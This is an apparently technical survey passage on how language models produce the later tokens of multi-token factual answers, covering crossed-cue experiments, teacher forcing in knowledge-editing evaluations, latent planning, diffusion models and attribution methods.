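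For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Paris" after "P" and "London" after "L".

| Question | Cue "P" | Cue "L" |
|---|---|---|
| Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics? (Paris) | Correct | Incorrect |
| Which city hosted the 1908 Olympics? (London) | Incorrect | Correct |

The model might also favour a start because it was more probable to begin with. The main results therefore include only questions whose correct start $t$ and incorrect start $t'$ had similar probabilities:

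$$\left|\log p(t \mid q) - \log p(t' \mid q)\right| \le 1.$$

Neither start can then be more than about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Sok and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the entropy over all the tokens the model wrote after the cue. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

A model that ignores the question once it has a start would have a fixed entropy $h(P)$ after "P" and $h(L)$ after "L". The correct start would therefore give the lower entropy for exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time. That would be the first question if $h(P)$ is lower and the second if $h(L)$ is lower. This includes a model that completes answers from bigrams, such as "Leon" followed by "ardo", or from any longer word sequence that depends only on the answer prefix.

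All four models tested were above 50%. The last two columns give the share of answers that exactly match an accepted answer.

| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently | Right answers, no cue | Right answers, correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 31.1% |
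| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 34.2% |

When Sok and colleagues kept only pairs in which both questions met the probability limit, the range was 60–66%. For Llama-3.1 8B, they reached the same conclusion using only the entropy of the token right after the cue. The question therefore affects the second token of the answer, at least sometimes, as well as the text that follows.

The last two columns show that models can often complete an answer even when they gave its correct start a low probability. On these questions, supplying the start roughly doubled the number of right answers in Llama-3.1 8B and had an even larger effect in Qwen and Gemma. This supports the claim that later tokens need less recall than the first. But the confidence results show that the models don't complete answers by bigram prediction alone. Given "P", a model may search its stored knowledge again, with fewer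 names to choose from. If so, the start makes recall easier, but the model still has to recall the rest of the name.

Both kinds of cue changed the model's answer on most questions and at similar rates. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correct cue changed 74% of answers and the incorrect cue 78%, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model has found the right one. The incorrect cue almost never led to a right answer, but most of the resulting answers were of the right type, such as another city when the question asked for a city.

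That is weaker evidence that the model uses the question than the confidence results are. Every incorrect cue comes from an answer of the same type, so its usual continuation may already give the right type of answer. "Leon" followed by "ardo" produces a person's name whatever the question is.

The preference for the correct start is also modest. In at least a third of the questions, the model continued the incorrect start more confidently. The preference may also come from a loose association rather than the fact itself. A question about an event in France could favour "Paris" over "London" even if the model knew nothing about the event. When Sok and colleagues paired only answers of the same type, such as cities with cities, the effect shrank only slightly. This makes answer type an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out associations with the topic. Whether the preference comes from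 the fact or an association, the continuation depends on more than the answer prefix.

A model may also favour the correct start over one alternative without being able to find it among many. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of questions, but picking the answer with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, the correct one led to a more confident continuation than the median alternative in 82.7% of cases, but a more confident one than the model's own choice in only 39.9%.

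### Scoring edited facts with the correct start in place

Researchers sometimes give models the correct start without intending to test completion. This happens in knowledge editing, which changes what a model answers to a particular question without retraining the whole model. To check whether an edit worked, many studies use teacher forcing and count how many answer tokens the model ranks first. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

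$$T = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{t}\, p(t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model's top token is the correct one and as 0 otherwise.

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model place the statue in "New York City", but the model still answers "Paris". The edit gets no credit for the first token. The test then supplies "New", and the model predicts "York". When the test supplies "New York", the model predicts "City", so the failed edit scores two out of three.

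In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They edited Llama-3-8B with five methods on 3,000 questions from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model, ROME and MEMIT rewrite selected weights, and GRACE and WISE store the edits in added modules. The table compares teacher forcing with free generation, in which the model continues from its own tokens. Each figure is the average share of answer tokens that match the target answer.

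| Method | Question only, teacher forcing | Question only, free generation | With instructions, teacher forcing | With instructions, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 99.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 76.5% | 83.8% | 59.2% |

When the test prompt is the same question as in the edit, most methods produce the first token reliably, and teacher forcing makes little difference. Teacher forcing matters much more when the prompt also contains task instructions, because scores then fall by 8–38 points under free generation.

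GRACE is the extreme case. When the prompt includes instructions, it produces almost none of the new answers, but it still scores 41% under teacher forcing. Nearly all of that score depends on tokens that the test supplied.

Teacher forcing explains only part of the best-known result in the paper. Averaged over methods and models, editing success on these questions fell from 95.6% under the usual tests to 38.9% under more realistic ones. The realistic tests also changed the prompt, the grading and the point at which the answer ends. The usual tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything wrong that the model adds afterwards. With instructions in the prompt, letting the model stop by itself cost every method except GRACE more than the switch to free generation had. (GRACE had almost nothing left to lose.)

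Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined tests of whether an edit to a model leaves unrelated facts unchanged. They ran these tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before making any edit. The model freely answered 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, and another language model then judged each answer right or wrong. The researchers used three measures.

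- S-accuracy is the share of answers in which every token matches the reference answer.
- T-accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing.
- C-accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer.

| Dataset | Measure | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
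|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | S-accuracy | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ZsRE | T-accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Multi-CounterFact | S-accuracy | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CounterFact | C-accuracy | 97.6% | 81.2% |

On ZsRE, T-accuracy is only three points higher when the model knows the fact. Even for facts it gets wrong, the model ranks 37.6% of the answer tokens first, close to the 41% that GRACE scored when its edits had mostly failed. The similarity may be partly coincidental because the datasets differ, but both scores count completion as recall.

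The low score for facts the model gets right has a different cause. S-accuracy of 0.5% means almost every reference answer contained at least one token that the model didn't rank first. This model tends to phrase its answers differently from the reference, for example as a full sentence. The missed token is probably often the first one. If so, T-accuracy mostly measures completion for both known and unknown facts. Liu and colleagues don't break the score down by position, so this is an inference.

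C-accuracy must be interpreted differently because it compares whole answers. Suppose the question is where someone works, the correct answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology", and the wrong one is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The probabilities below are invented, and each state's name counts as one token.

| Answer | First token | "Institute" after it | "of Technology" after that | Whole answer |
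|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |

The question makes "Illinois" twice as likely as "Massachusetts", but the wrong answer ends up more likely because "Institute" follows "Massachusetts" more often. With other names, the same effect could produce a right answer even if the model hasn't learned the fact. The 81.2% for facts the model gets wrong may include such cases, as well as cases where the model has learned part of the fact, since it can get an employer wrong and still correctly rank Illinois above Massachusetts. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much completion contributes.

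Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions right after the question, before and after the edit. The input then contains no part of the answer, although the comparison covers only the first token. It's also much more sensitive than T-accuracy. When they edited the model repeatedly on ZsRE while weakening the constraint that protects unrelated facts, T-accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 43.4%. With the weakest constraint, however, the model kept its original top prediction for only 29.4% of the questions.

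## When do later tokens still depend on the question?

A later token depends on the question when the answer prefix still fits more than one answer. After "New", a model asked for India's capital needs the question to choose "Delhi" over "York" or "Zealand". After "Leon", the first part of "Leonardo", far fewer continuations are plausible. So recall doesn't always end with the first token, and in a date or a large number it may continue through the last token.

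### The decisive token

The decisive token of an answer is the first one that singles out the entity, meaning that only one plausible answer to that kind of question begins with the tokens so far. The examples below treat each word as one token.

| Answer | Others in the set with the same first token | Decisive token |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | San Francisco, San Diego | Antonio |
| United Arab Emirates | United States, United Kingdom | Arab |
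| Michael Faraday | Michael Jordan, Michael Jackson | Faraday |
| The Beatles | The Who, The Kinks | Beatles |

In the last row, a model could produce "The" using only the information that the question asks for a band. Explaining how it produced that token would reveal very little about how it recalled the Beatles as the answer.

In dates and numbers, later tokens still depend on the question. In "July 20, 1969", the month doesn't determine the day, and the day doesn't determine the year, so a model has to use stored information about the first Moon landing to produce each part correctly. In a city's population, nearly every group of digits is new information.

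Whether the first token identifies the answer also depends on the writing system. The English names of Singapore and New Zealand differ from the first letter, but their Chinese names (新加坡 and 新西兰) begin with the same character. If a tokenizer gives that character its own token, the first token could begin either name, so the next token still depends on the question.

The decisive token also depends on which answers are in the set. The decisive token of "New Delhi" is "Delhi" among all place names but "New" among national capitals, because no other national capital has a name that starts with "New". A model that used only the fact that the question asks for a national capital could therefore write "Delhi" after "New" without using the word "India".

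### How much the question adds

The decisive token is a fact about names, and a model may or may not use the question when it gets there. One way to check is to compare the probability of a token with and without the question. With $q$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ for the answer prefix, the question adds

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

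With natural logarithms, the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Answer prefix | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | Added by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | New | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.9 nats |
| ardo | Leon | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.1 nats |

A small value shows that a model could have done nearly as well without the question, but not that the model ignored the question. "ardo" starts at a probability of 0.90, so even a rise to certainty would add only 0.105 nats.

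The sum of $\Delta_t$ over all the tokens is the question's effect on the log probability of the whole answer, so we can calculate each token's share of that effect. Suppose the question raises the probability of "New" from 0.001 to 0.90, an increase of 6.8 nats in log probability. "Delhi" then accounts for the other 3.9 nats of the 10.7 total, or 36%. If the question raises the probability of "Leon" from 0.0005 to 0.90, "ardo" accounts for just over 1% of the total.

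The second term is awkward to measure because a model always predicts from some text. Measuring the probability "without the question" means choosing a neutral context to replace the question, which could be the bare word "New", a phrase such as "The answer is New", or an average over many unrelated questions. The choice can change the result a great deal, so a figure means little unless its neutral context is reported. After "The capital city is New", for example, the probability of "Delhi" might already be 0.60, and the full question would then add only 0.5 nats. The other 3.4 nats came from the relation, which this context already states. Comparing a bare context with one that keeps the relation can therefore separate what the relation adds from what the subject adds.

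The measure can also be negative. If "York" has a probability of 0.35 after a bare "New" and 0.01 after "The capital of India is New", the question has lowered its log probability by 3.6 nats. That would be good evidence that the model is still using the question at the second token. The crossed-cue control also suggested this, though it compared the model's confidence after each start, not the probability of the right token.

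Even a large $\Delta_t$ does not identify the mechanism. The model might use the question again to recall more information, or it might output the rest of a name it had already selected before writing "New".

### Recall in the middle of a list

Each item in a list has at least one decisive token, so lists are useful for studying recall after an answer has begun. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts such as "List three cities from China:" and kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct.

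| Dataset | Subjects | All three correct, Llama-3 | All three correct, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

They examined the model just before it produced each answer. Before the second answer, for example, the input would end with "1. Beijing 2." and the next token would be the start of "Shanghai".

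First they used causal tracing, with noise on the subject, here "China". At the second answer, restoring the most important attention or MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.55. The noise must have done damage on a similar scale, even though "Beijing" was still intact in the prompt. One correct answer was therefore not enough for the model to find the next without the subject. (Noise can also mislead a model, for instance by making "China" look like another country, so the effect may overstate how much the model needs the subject.)

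The important sites were much the same as for a single fact. MLPs mattered in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last position, while attention mattered in the middle layers at the last position.

Adding noise to the previous answers had about as large an effect. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that can't read "Beijing" properly may write it again. Yan and Jia used two further methods to find out what the model takes from each part of the prompt.

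The first, which they call Token Lens, isolates what an attention layer brings from chosen tokens $T$ to the last position:

$$a_T^{(l)} = W_O^{(l)}\,\mathrm{Concat}_i\Big(\sum_{j \in T} p_j^{(l,i)}\, v_j^{(l,i)}\Big).$$

Here $p_j^{(l,i)}$ is the weight that head $i$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$, $v_j^{(l,i)}$ is the vector it reads there, and $W_O^{(l)}$ combines the heads. Unembedding the result shows which tokens this attention promotes or suppresses. The second method, attention knockout, measures how blocking the chosen tokens changes the scores from the MLPs.

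- **The subject.** Attention to "China" mainly promotes the word "China" itself in the middle layers. The MLPs use this information to promote the answers.
- **Previous answers.** In late layers, attention to "Beijing" lowers the score of "Beijing", and the MLPs strengthen this suppression. But the MLPs also use "Beijing" to promote cities not yet listed, though less than they use the subject.

At every step, the MLPs promote all three answers, including those already written. From about layer 28, both attention and MLPs suppress the written ones. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a pointer to the next item. Promotion and suppression aren't cleanly divided between attention heads, since heads that promoted tokens more often also tended to suppress them more often.

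So the model uses the subject again at each new entity, well after it has begun answering. It is less certain whether the model looks up the facts again. Yan and Jia say they can't tell whether it recalls them from its weights or amplifies something it has already recalled, and they think it may reuse work from earlier answers. Their results also cover only the first token of each answer. They examined how the model starts the song title "Shape of You" but not how it gets from "Shape" to "You". They used one prompt template per model and dataset, and the correct lists of songs and films are probably mostly for famous performers.

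### The case for a plan

A model might also recall a single name, such as New York City, as a whole before it writes anything, then produce "York" and "City" from that representation. This is the strongest alternative to the recall-and-completion account. Because one recall would supply the whole name, later tokens could become readable in shallower layers than the first and still depend on the question.

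Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, looked for such a representation in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, by transplanting the hidden state at a single position into an unrelated prompt. In their illustration, the state comes from "in" at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the new prompt is a generic request such as "Tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried information about the whole name.

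The method worked best with a ten-token prompt trained for the purpose. Across 1,000 test positions in ordinary text, the model's second token then matched what it would have written in the original context in just over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table of bigram frequencies. When the model was more than 90% confident in its next token, the match rate rose to 95%.

Information about the second token was easiest to extract from the middle layers, while information about the immediate next token was easiest to extract from the last layer. This is also consistent with a plan, because attention at later positions can use a plan only if it exists fairly low in the network.

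Two other methods have found whole names or concepts before they appear in the text. Morand and colleagues applied their name decoder to Phi-2's representation at "landmark" in "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and it produced "Eiffel Tower". In a separate test, they trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's representation into that of its country. The model could then write the country's name correctly in 74% of new cases. This is close to the evidence needed to support the rival account, although many country names are only one token long.

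*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* adds evidence that such representations affect the output. In its leading example, a model has to work out "black hole" as an unstated step before answering "event horizon". Across 2,400 such multi-step prompts and five models, the better version of the method ranked the expected concept in its top ten 54.5% of the time on average. Swapping one concept's representation for another's shifted the answers towards those matching the new concept. However, the swapped concept was an intermediate step, so the test doesn't show that a model uses a plan to produce the later tokens of a name.

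### How strong is the evidence?

The 48% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the transplanted state, because Pal and colleagues supplied the first token when they tested the second. The model had both the transplanted state and the word "New" when it predicted "York". The right comparison would give the model the same trained prompt and the same "New" without the transplanted state, which is the neutral context that the second term of $\Delta_t$ requires. A bigram table is an easier baseline to beat, since GPT-J can better predict what follows "New" in a given kind of sentence.

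The linear models avoid this problem because they predict the second token from the hidden state alone. At the middle layer where the trained prompt did best, they were about 25% accurate. They beat bigrams by much less than the trained prompt did, but their result is cleaner evidence that the state holds some information about the token after next.

For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at one, two and three tokens beyond the next, similar to or slightly below the average for all text. If models planned whole names and little else, accuracy should have been higher for names than for ordinary phrases.

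When a later token can be read early from the model's activations, this could also be a by-product of predicting the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, training teaches the model to compute things at one position only because later positions will need them. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

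To separate breadcrumbs from pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens aren't used to adjust what the model computes at earlier positions. Such a model can leave breadcrumbs but can't learn to pre-cache. These are the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, where a lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
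| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Removing pre-caching raised the loss by 0.12, while removing all access to earlier positions raised it by 2.05. At this size, then, most of the benefit of earlier positions doesn't depend on pre-caching. Pre-caching became more important in larger Pythia models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. On an artificial task that required pre-caching, small transformers learned to do it, and myopic ones failed almost completely.

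Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, provide newer evidence for breadcrumbs. They switched off individual features, which are directions in a model's internal states, in Gemma 2 2B. For each one, they compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next prediction:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

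where $i$ is the position of the feature and $d_j$ is how far the prediction of token $j$ shifts. A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less to these maps than features with a low $Q$, so the features that make later tokens predictable are mostly those that serve the next one. In very small models trained on children's stories, however, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching isn't always a minor factor.

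Neither result rules out a representation of the whole name. Representing New York City helps predict "New", so training can favor it even in a myopic model, and the same representation could then supply "York". Breadcrumbs and pre-caching are explanations of why training produces a representation, and they don't settle whether later tokens use it. Averages over all text are weak evidence on that question because names make up only part of the text.

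### Planning beyond names

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher standard for planning than being able to read a later word from the model's internal state. A plan must cause the model both to write the planned word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write the next word, "is", with or without that representation, so it isn't a plan in their sense.

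Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" will follow. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest wrote "an" reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed.

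They consider the objection that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. They answer it with a similar result for "there is 1 dog", which is clearly not a single word. For names, however, the hypothesis is that the model does treat the whole name as one unit. If it treats "New York City" this way, the representation that produces "New" could also produce "York". Their second condition also becomes easy to meet, since "New" is already part of the planned name.

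Longer plans are less common. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, Qwen-3 14B produced a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. Steering the model's rhyme features often changed the rhyme, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the words the model had written without steering.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2B on a couplet from earlier work, which had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" or "habit" before starting the line. They count a future word as planned only if suppressing a feature for it changes the next token and at least one token between that token and the future word, and removes the future word from the output. Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but nothing met these criteria, and its features for "habit" affected the output only at the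 last step. On programming tasks, the same model planned only some of the time.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information a classifier can read from information that has a causal effect. Of the models it tested on couplets, only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active planning site at the line break. The task matters too. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before the first output token contained information mainly about the next few tokens when the text came from a formal grammar, but also about tokens further ahead when the model had to find a path.

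These negative results are only weak evidence against plans for names. To reach a planned rhyme, the model has to build a sentence that leads to a word several words away, whereas "York" comes right after "New" and the model has nothing to arrange in between.

### A plan, a bigram or a second recall

A strong bigram and a plan can give the same output. After "Leon", both predict "ardo", so a bigram subnetwork would be enough to produce it. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a name whose first token is usually followed by something else, such as "New Delhi". If the model writes "Delhi" where the bigram favours "York", it must have used something besides the current token.

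That still doesn't show that the model planned "Delhi" before writing "New", because it might recall "Delhi" from the question afterward. Activation patching and blocked attention could help distinguish the two possibilities. An experimenter could give the model the input "The capital of India is New" and make one change at a time while keeping "New" fixed.

| Change | If the model uses a plan stored at "is" | If the model recalls again from the question |
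|---|---|---|
| Replace the state at "is" with the state at "in" from the Statue of Liberty prompt | "York" becomes likely | "Delhi" stays likely |
| Stop the position of "New" from attending to "India" | "Delhi" stays likely | "Delhi" becomes less likely |

A model that relied only on the bigram would favour "York" throughout. Pal and colleagues ran the transplants closest to the first row, but they put the state into a prompt with no competing question.

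The test can't distinguish whether the state at "is" contains the name "New Delhi" or a copy of the subject, India. Patching the state would change the continuation in both cases, but with a copied subject the model would still have to recall the second token. A lens that decodes whole names could help tell which one the state contains. A model could also use both routes, in which case each change would have only a partial effect.

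### Names written in any order

Unlike models that write left to right, masked diffusion models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, fills in the one with the most confident prediction, and repeats, so it can write "York" before "New".

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports how well edits work when the new fact has a longer answer. The edits used the same basic method in two left-to-right models, LLaMA and Qwen, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The table gives the success rate on 200 facts for each answer length.

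| Model | Order of writing | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Left to right | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | Left to right | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| LLaDA | Any order | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Dream | Any order | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

When LLaDA failed on an answer of two or more tokens, 60–74% of its outputs still had at least one correct token in the right place. For example, an edit meant to place Lionel Messi at "Inter Miami" could produce "Miami" without "Inter", so neither end of the name has to come first.

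The cause is surprising, because a correct start usually helps an ordinary left-to-right model with the rest of the answer. The researchers took cases in which LLaDA predicted every token of the new answer correctly while all the positions were still masked, and then revealed the correct first token. In 33–53% of these cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong.

Forcing LLaDA to fill in the answer from left to right did not fix the failures. Success rates were 0.54 for two tokens and 0.25 for four, slightly worse than with the default order. The edit failed because it had been tuned only on fully masked answers, not on partly written ones. Tuning it on partly revealed answers as well raised success on four-token answers from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream. Edits to left-to-right models don't have this gap, because their tuning already conditions each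 token on the ones before it.

The edited LLaDA could predict every token of the new name from the question alone, but failed to predict some of them once part of the name was filled in. This is nearly the reverse of failed edits that score well under teacher forcing, where the model can continue the new answer once a test supplies its start but can't produce that start. Recalling the parts of a name and continuing a partly written one are therefore separable abilities, at least for facts inserted by editing. Facts learned in ordinary training may behave differently, since diffusion models see partly masked text throughout their training.

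## What does an analysis of the first token leave out?

Most studies of how models recall facts score one token per answer, so they leave out how the model produces the rest of the name. They can still correctly identify where the model retrieves the fact, but that depends on how much the first token reveals about the answer. For an answer like "San Antonio" or "The Beatles", the first token may reveal very little.

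### Which token the studies score

Three of the main studies of recall select their facts in different ways, but all of them measure single tokens.

| Study | Condition for including a fact | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | The model's text names the correct answer before any other capitalised word | Probability of the correct answer token |
| Geva and colleagues | The model's next token is correct | That token's probability, or whether it ranks first |
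| Yan and Jia | All three answers in a list are correct in full | Scores for the first token of each answer |

Geva and colleagues say explicitly that they keep longer answers in the sample and treat the predicted token as the answer, even if it is only the start of a name. Yan and Jia do the same for each item in a list. Meng and colleagues write about the answer as a whole, but they report the probability of "the correct object token", which averaged 27.0% in normal runs and 8.47% with noise on the subject. They mention no limit on answer length in describing how they chose the 1,000 facts, so they probably scored longer answers by the first token too.

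How a study decides which facts to include also matters. If it checks only the next token, it counts "New" as a correct answer about the Statue of Liberty's location, even if the model would have continued with "Jersey". Yan and Jia avoid this by checking whole answers strictly. For example, they reject "Mission: Impossible" if the dataset lists only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Their results therefore concern answers that the model finished correctly, but they don't show how it finished them.

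Scoring only first tokens can also make two different answers look identical. In one of their sample responses, Llama-3 lists "The Devil Wears Prada" and then "The Iron Lady" as films with Meryl Streep. Under the mechanism they describe, the model suppresses the first title and promotes the second, but both start with "The", so they have the same first-token score. If the averages include lists like this, they understate the contrast between suppression and promotion.

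Sometimes the scored token isn't the start of the answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from the dataset that Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues used. One prompt says that a person "professionally plays the sport of ice", and the expected answer is "hockey". Such prompts arise because Meng and colleagues let the model continue each sentence until it reached the expected answer, and here it wrote "ice" first. The experiment then treats "hockey" as a recalled fact, although the model could produce it just by completing the phrase "ice hockey".

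Cases like this seem to be uncommon. Noise on the subject raised the probability of the correct token in 22 of the 1,209 prompts, and lowered it by less than 40% in another 37. These 59 prompts are about 5% of the sample, and only some of them reveal the answer.

### Why researchers score one token

Scoring the first token gives one number per fact, which makes it easy to compare thousands of possible changes to the network. The input at that point contains only the question, so the model can't be completing or copying something it has just written. Later tokens are harder to compare. For example, if a patch changes "New" to "Paris", no second token corresponds to "York".

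Another reason is the amount of computation required. Meng and colleagues restored states at every position and layer and repeated each test with ten samples of noise. For a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model, restoring each of the 480 states ten times takes 4,800 runs per fact.

Analyzing later tokens need not take much more computation. A transformer makes a prediction at every position, so a single run on the question followed by "New York" gives the probabilities of "New", "York" and "City". This method, called teacher forcing, also prevents answers from diverging because it supplies the answer's tokens. It takes more computation if researchers also patch the states at "New" and "York", or let the patched model generate its own answer.

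### One answer, two percentages

Suppose an attribution method divides the credit for "New York City" between the subject (the Statue of Liberty) and the answer prefix. The contributions below are invented, and for simplicity nothing else in the prompt contributes. They are in nats of log probability, so they can be added across tokens.

| Token | From the subject | From the answer prefix | Total |
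|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| York | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| City | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Whole answer | 3.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |

In an analysis of "New" alone, the subject accounts for everything, because there is no answer prefix yet. Over the whole answer, "New York City", the subject contributes only 3.3 of 10.8 nats, or 31%. Using the first result to explain the whole answer would overstate the subject's direct contribution more than threefold.

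The same table can also support the first-token analysis. "New" accounts for 3.0 of the 3.3 nats that come from the subject, or 91%. The first token therefore captures nearly all of the relevant effect if the aim is to find where the model retrieves the fact about the statue. It is a mistake, though, to use this result about retrieval to explain how the model wrote the whole name.

However, the 91% depends on the name. The following contributions, also invented, are for the answer to a question about the location of the Alamo, a historic mission in Texas.

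| Token | From the subject | From the answer prefix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| San | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Antonio | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Whole answer | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Here the subject accounts for 80% of the whole answer, but only 0.5 of its 4.0 nats, about 13%, fall on the first token. An analysis of "San" alone would again give the subject a 100% share, but would miss its other 3.5 nats. Both names produce the same first-token result, so we can't use it to tell the two kinds of name apart.

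The 31% for "New York City" depends on counting only direct contributions. "New" is in the input because the model produced it, and in this example the model did so entirely from the subject. Tracing the credit for "New" and "York" back to whatever produced them would assign all 10.8 nats to the statue.

### The question behind an attribution

To make such differences explicit, Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an "Attribution Contract", a statement of five choices. For the Statue of Liberty prompt, the choices might be as follows.

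| Choice | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Score | The raw score, probability or log probability of a token |
| What stays fixed | Nothing, or "New" when the aim is to explain "York" |
| Output | "York" alone, or the whole name |
| Generation process | Left to right, or in any order, as in a diffusion model |
| Eligible features | Only the words of the prompt, or the answer prefix as well |

When the output is the first token, two of these choices largely disappear, because there is no answer prefix to hold fixed or assign credit to. First-token studies can therefore leave them unstated, but from the second token on, they can change the result.

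Nguyen measured the effect on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a set of real search queries. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers were up to 16 tokens long. The attribution method, Integrated Gradients, starts from an empty input in which every token's vector is zero and moves in small steps to the real input. At each step, it measures how a small change in each token's vector would affect the score of the output token, and then it adds up the results:

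$$A_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $x$ is the real input, $x^0$ is the empty one, $f$ is the score, and $A_i$ is the credit for input component $i$. When every token in the input could receive credit, the average shares were as follows.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| Answer tokens already generated | 29% |
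| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The chat template consists of formatting tokens that separate the messages. Much of its share of the credit goes to a marker at the start of the text, which tends to attract attention whatever the text is about. Without the template, the generated tokens would have 45% and the question 39%.

These shares don't measure how much a name such as "New York City" depends on its own first token. The answers can be up to 16 tokens long and are often sentences, so the generated tokens can include ordinary words before the name. The shares are also based on the size of each contribution, whether it is positive or negative.

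Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. This changed how the prompt's tokens ranked in importance. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

A prompt-level explanation needs its own calculation, because deleting the generated tokens from the first set of results gives a different order. The two analyses take different paths from the empty input to the real one. The first fades in "New" together with the question, while the second keeps "New" fully present from the start, so the model already has the beginning of the answer as the question's words fade in.

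The choice of score had a similar effect.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score and log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw score and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

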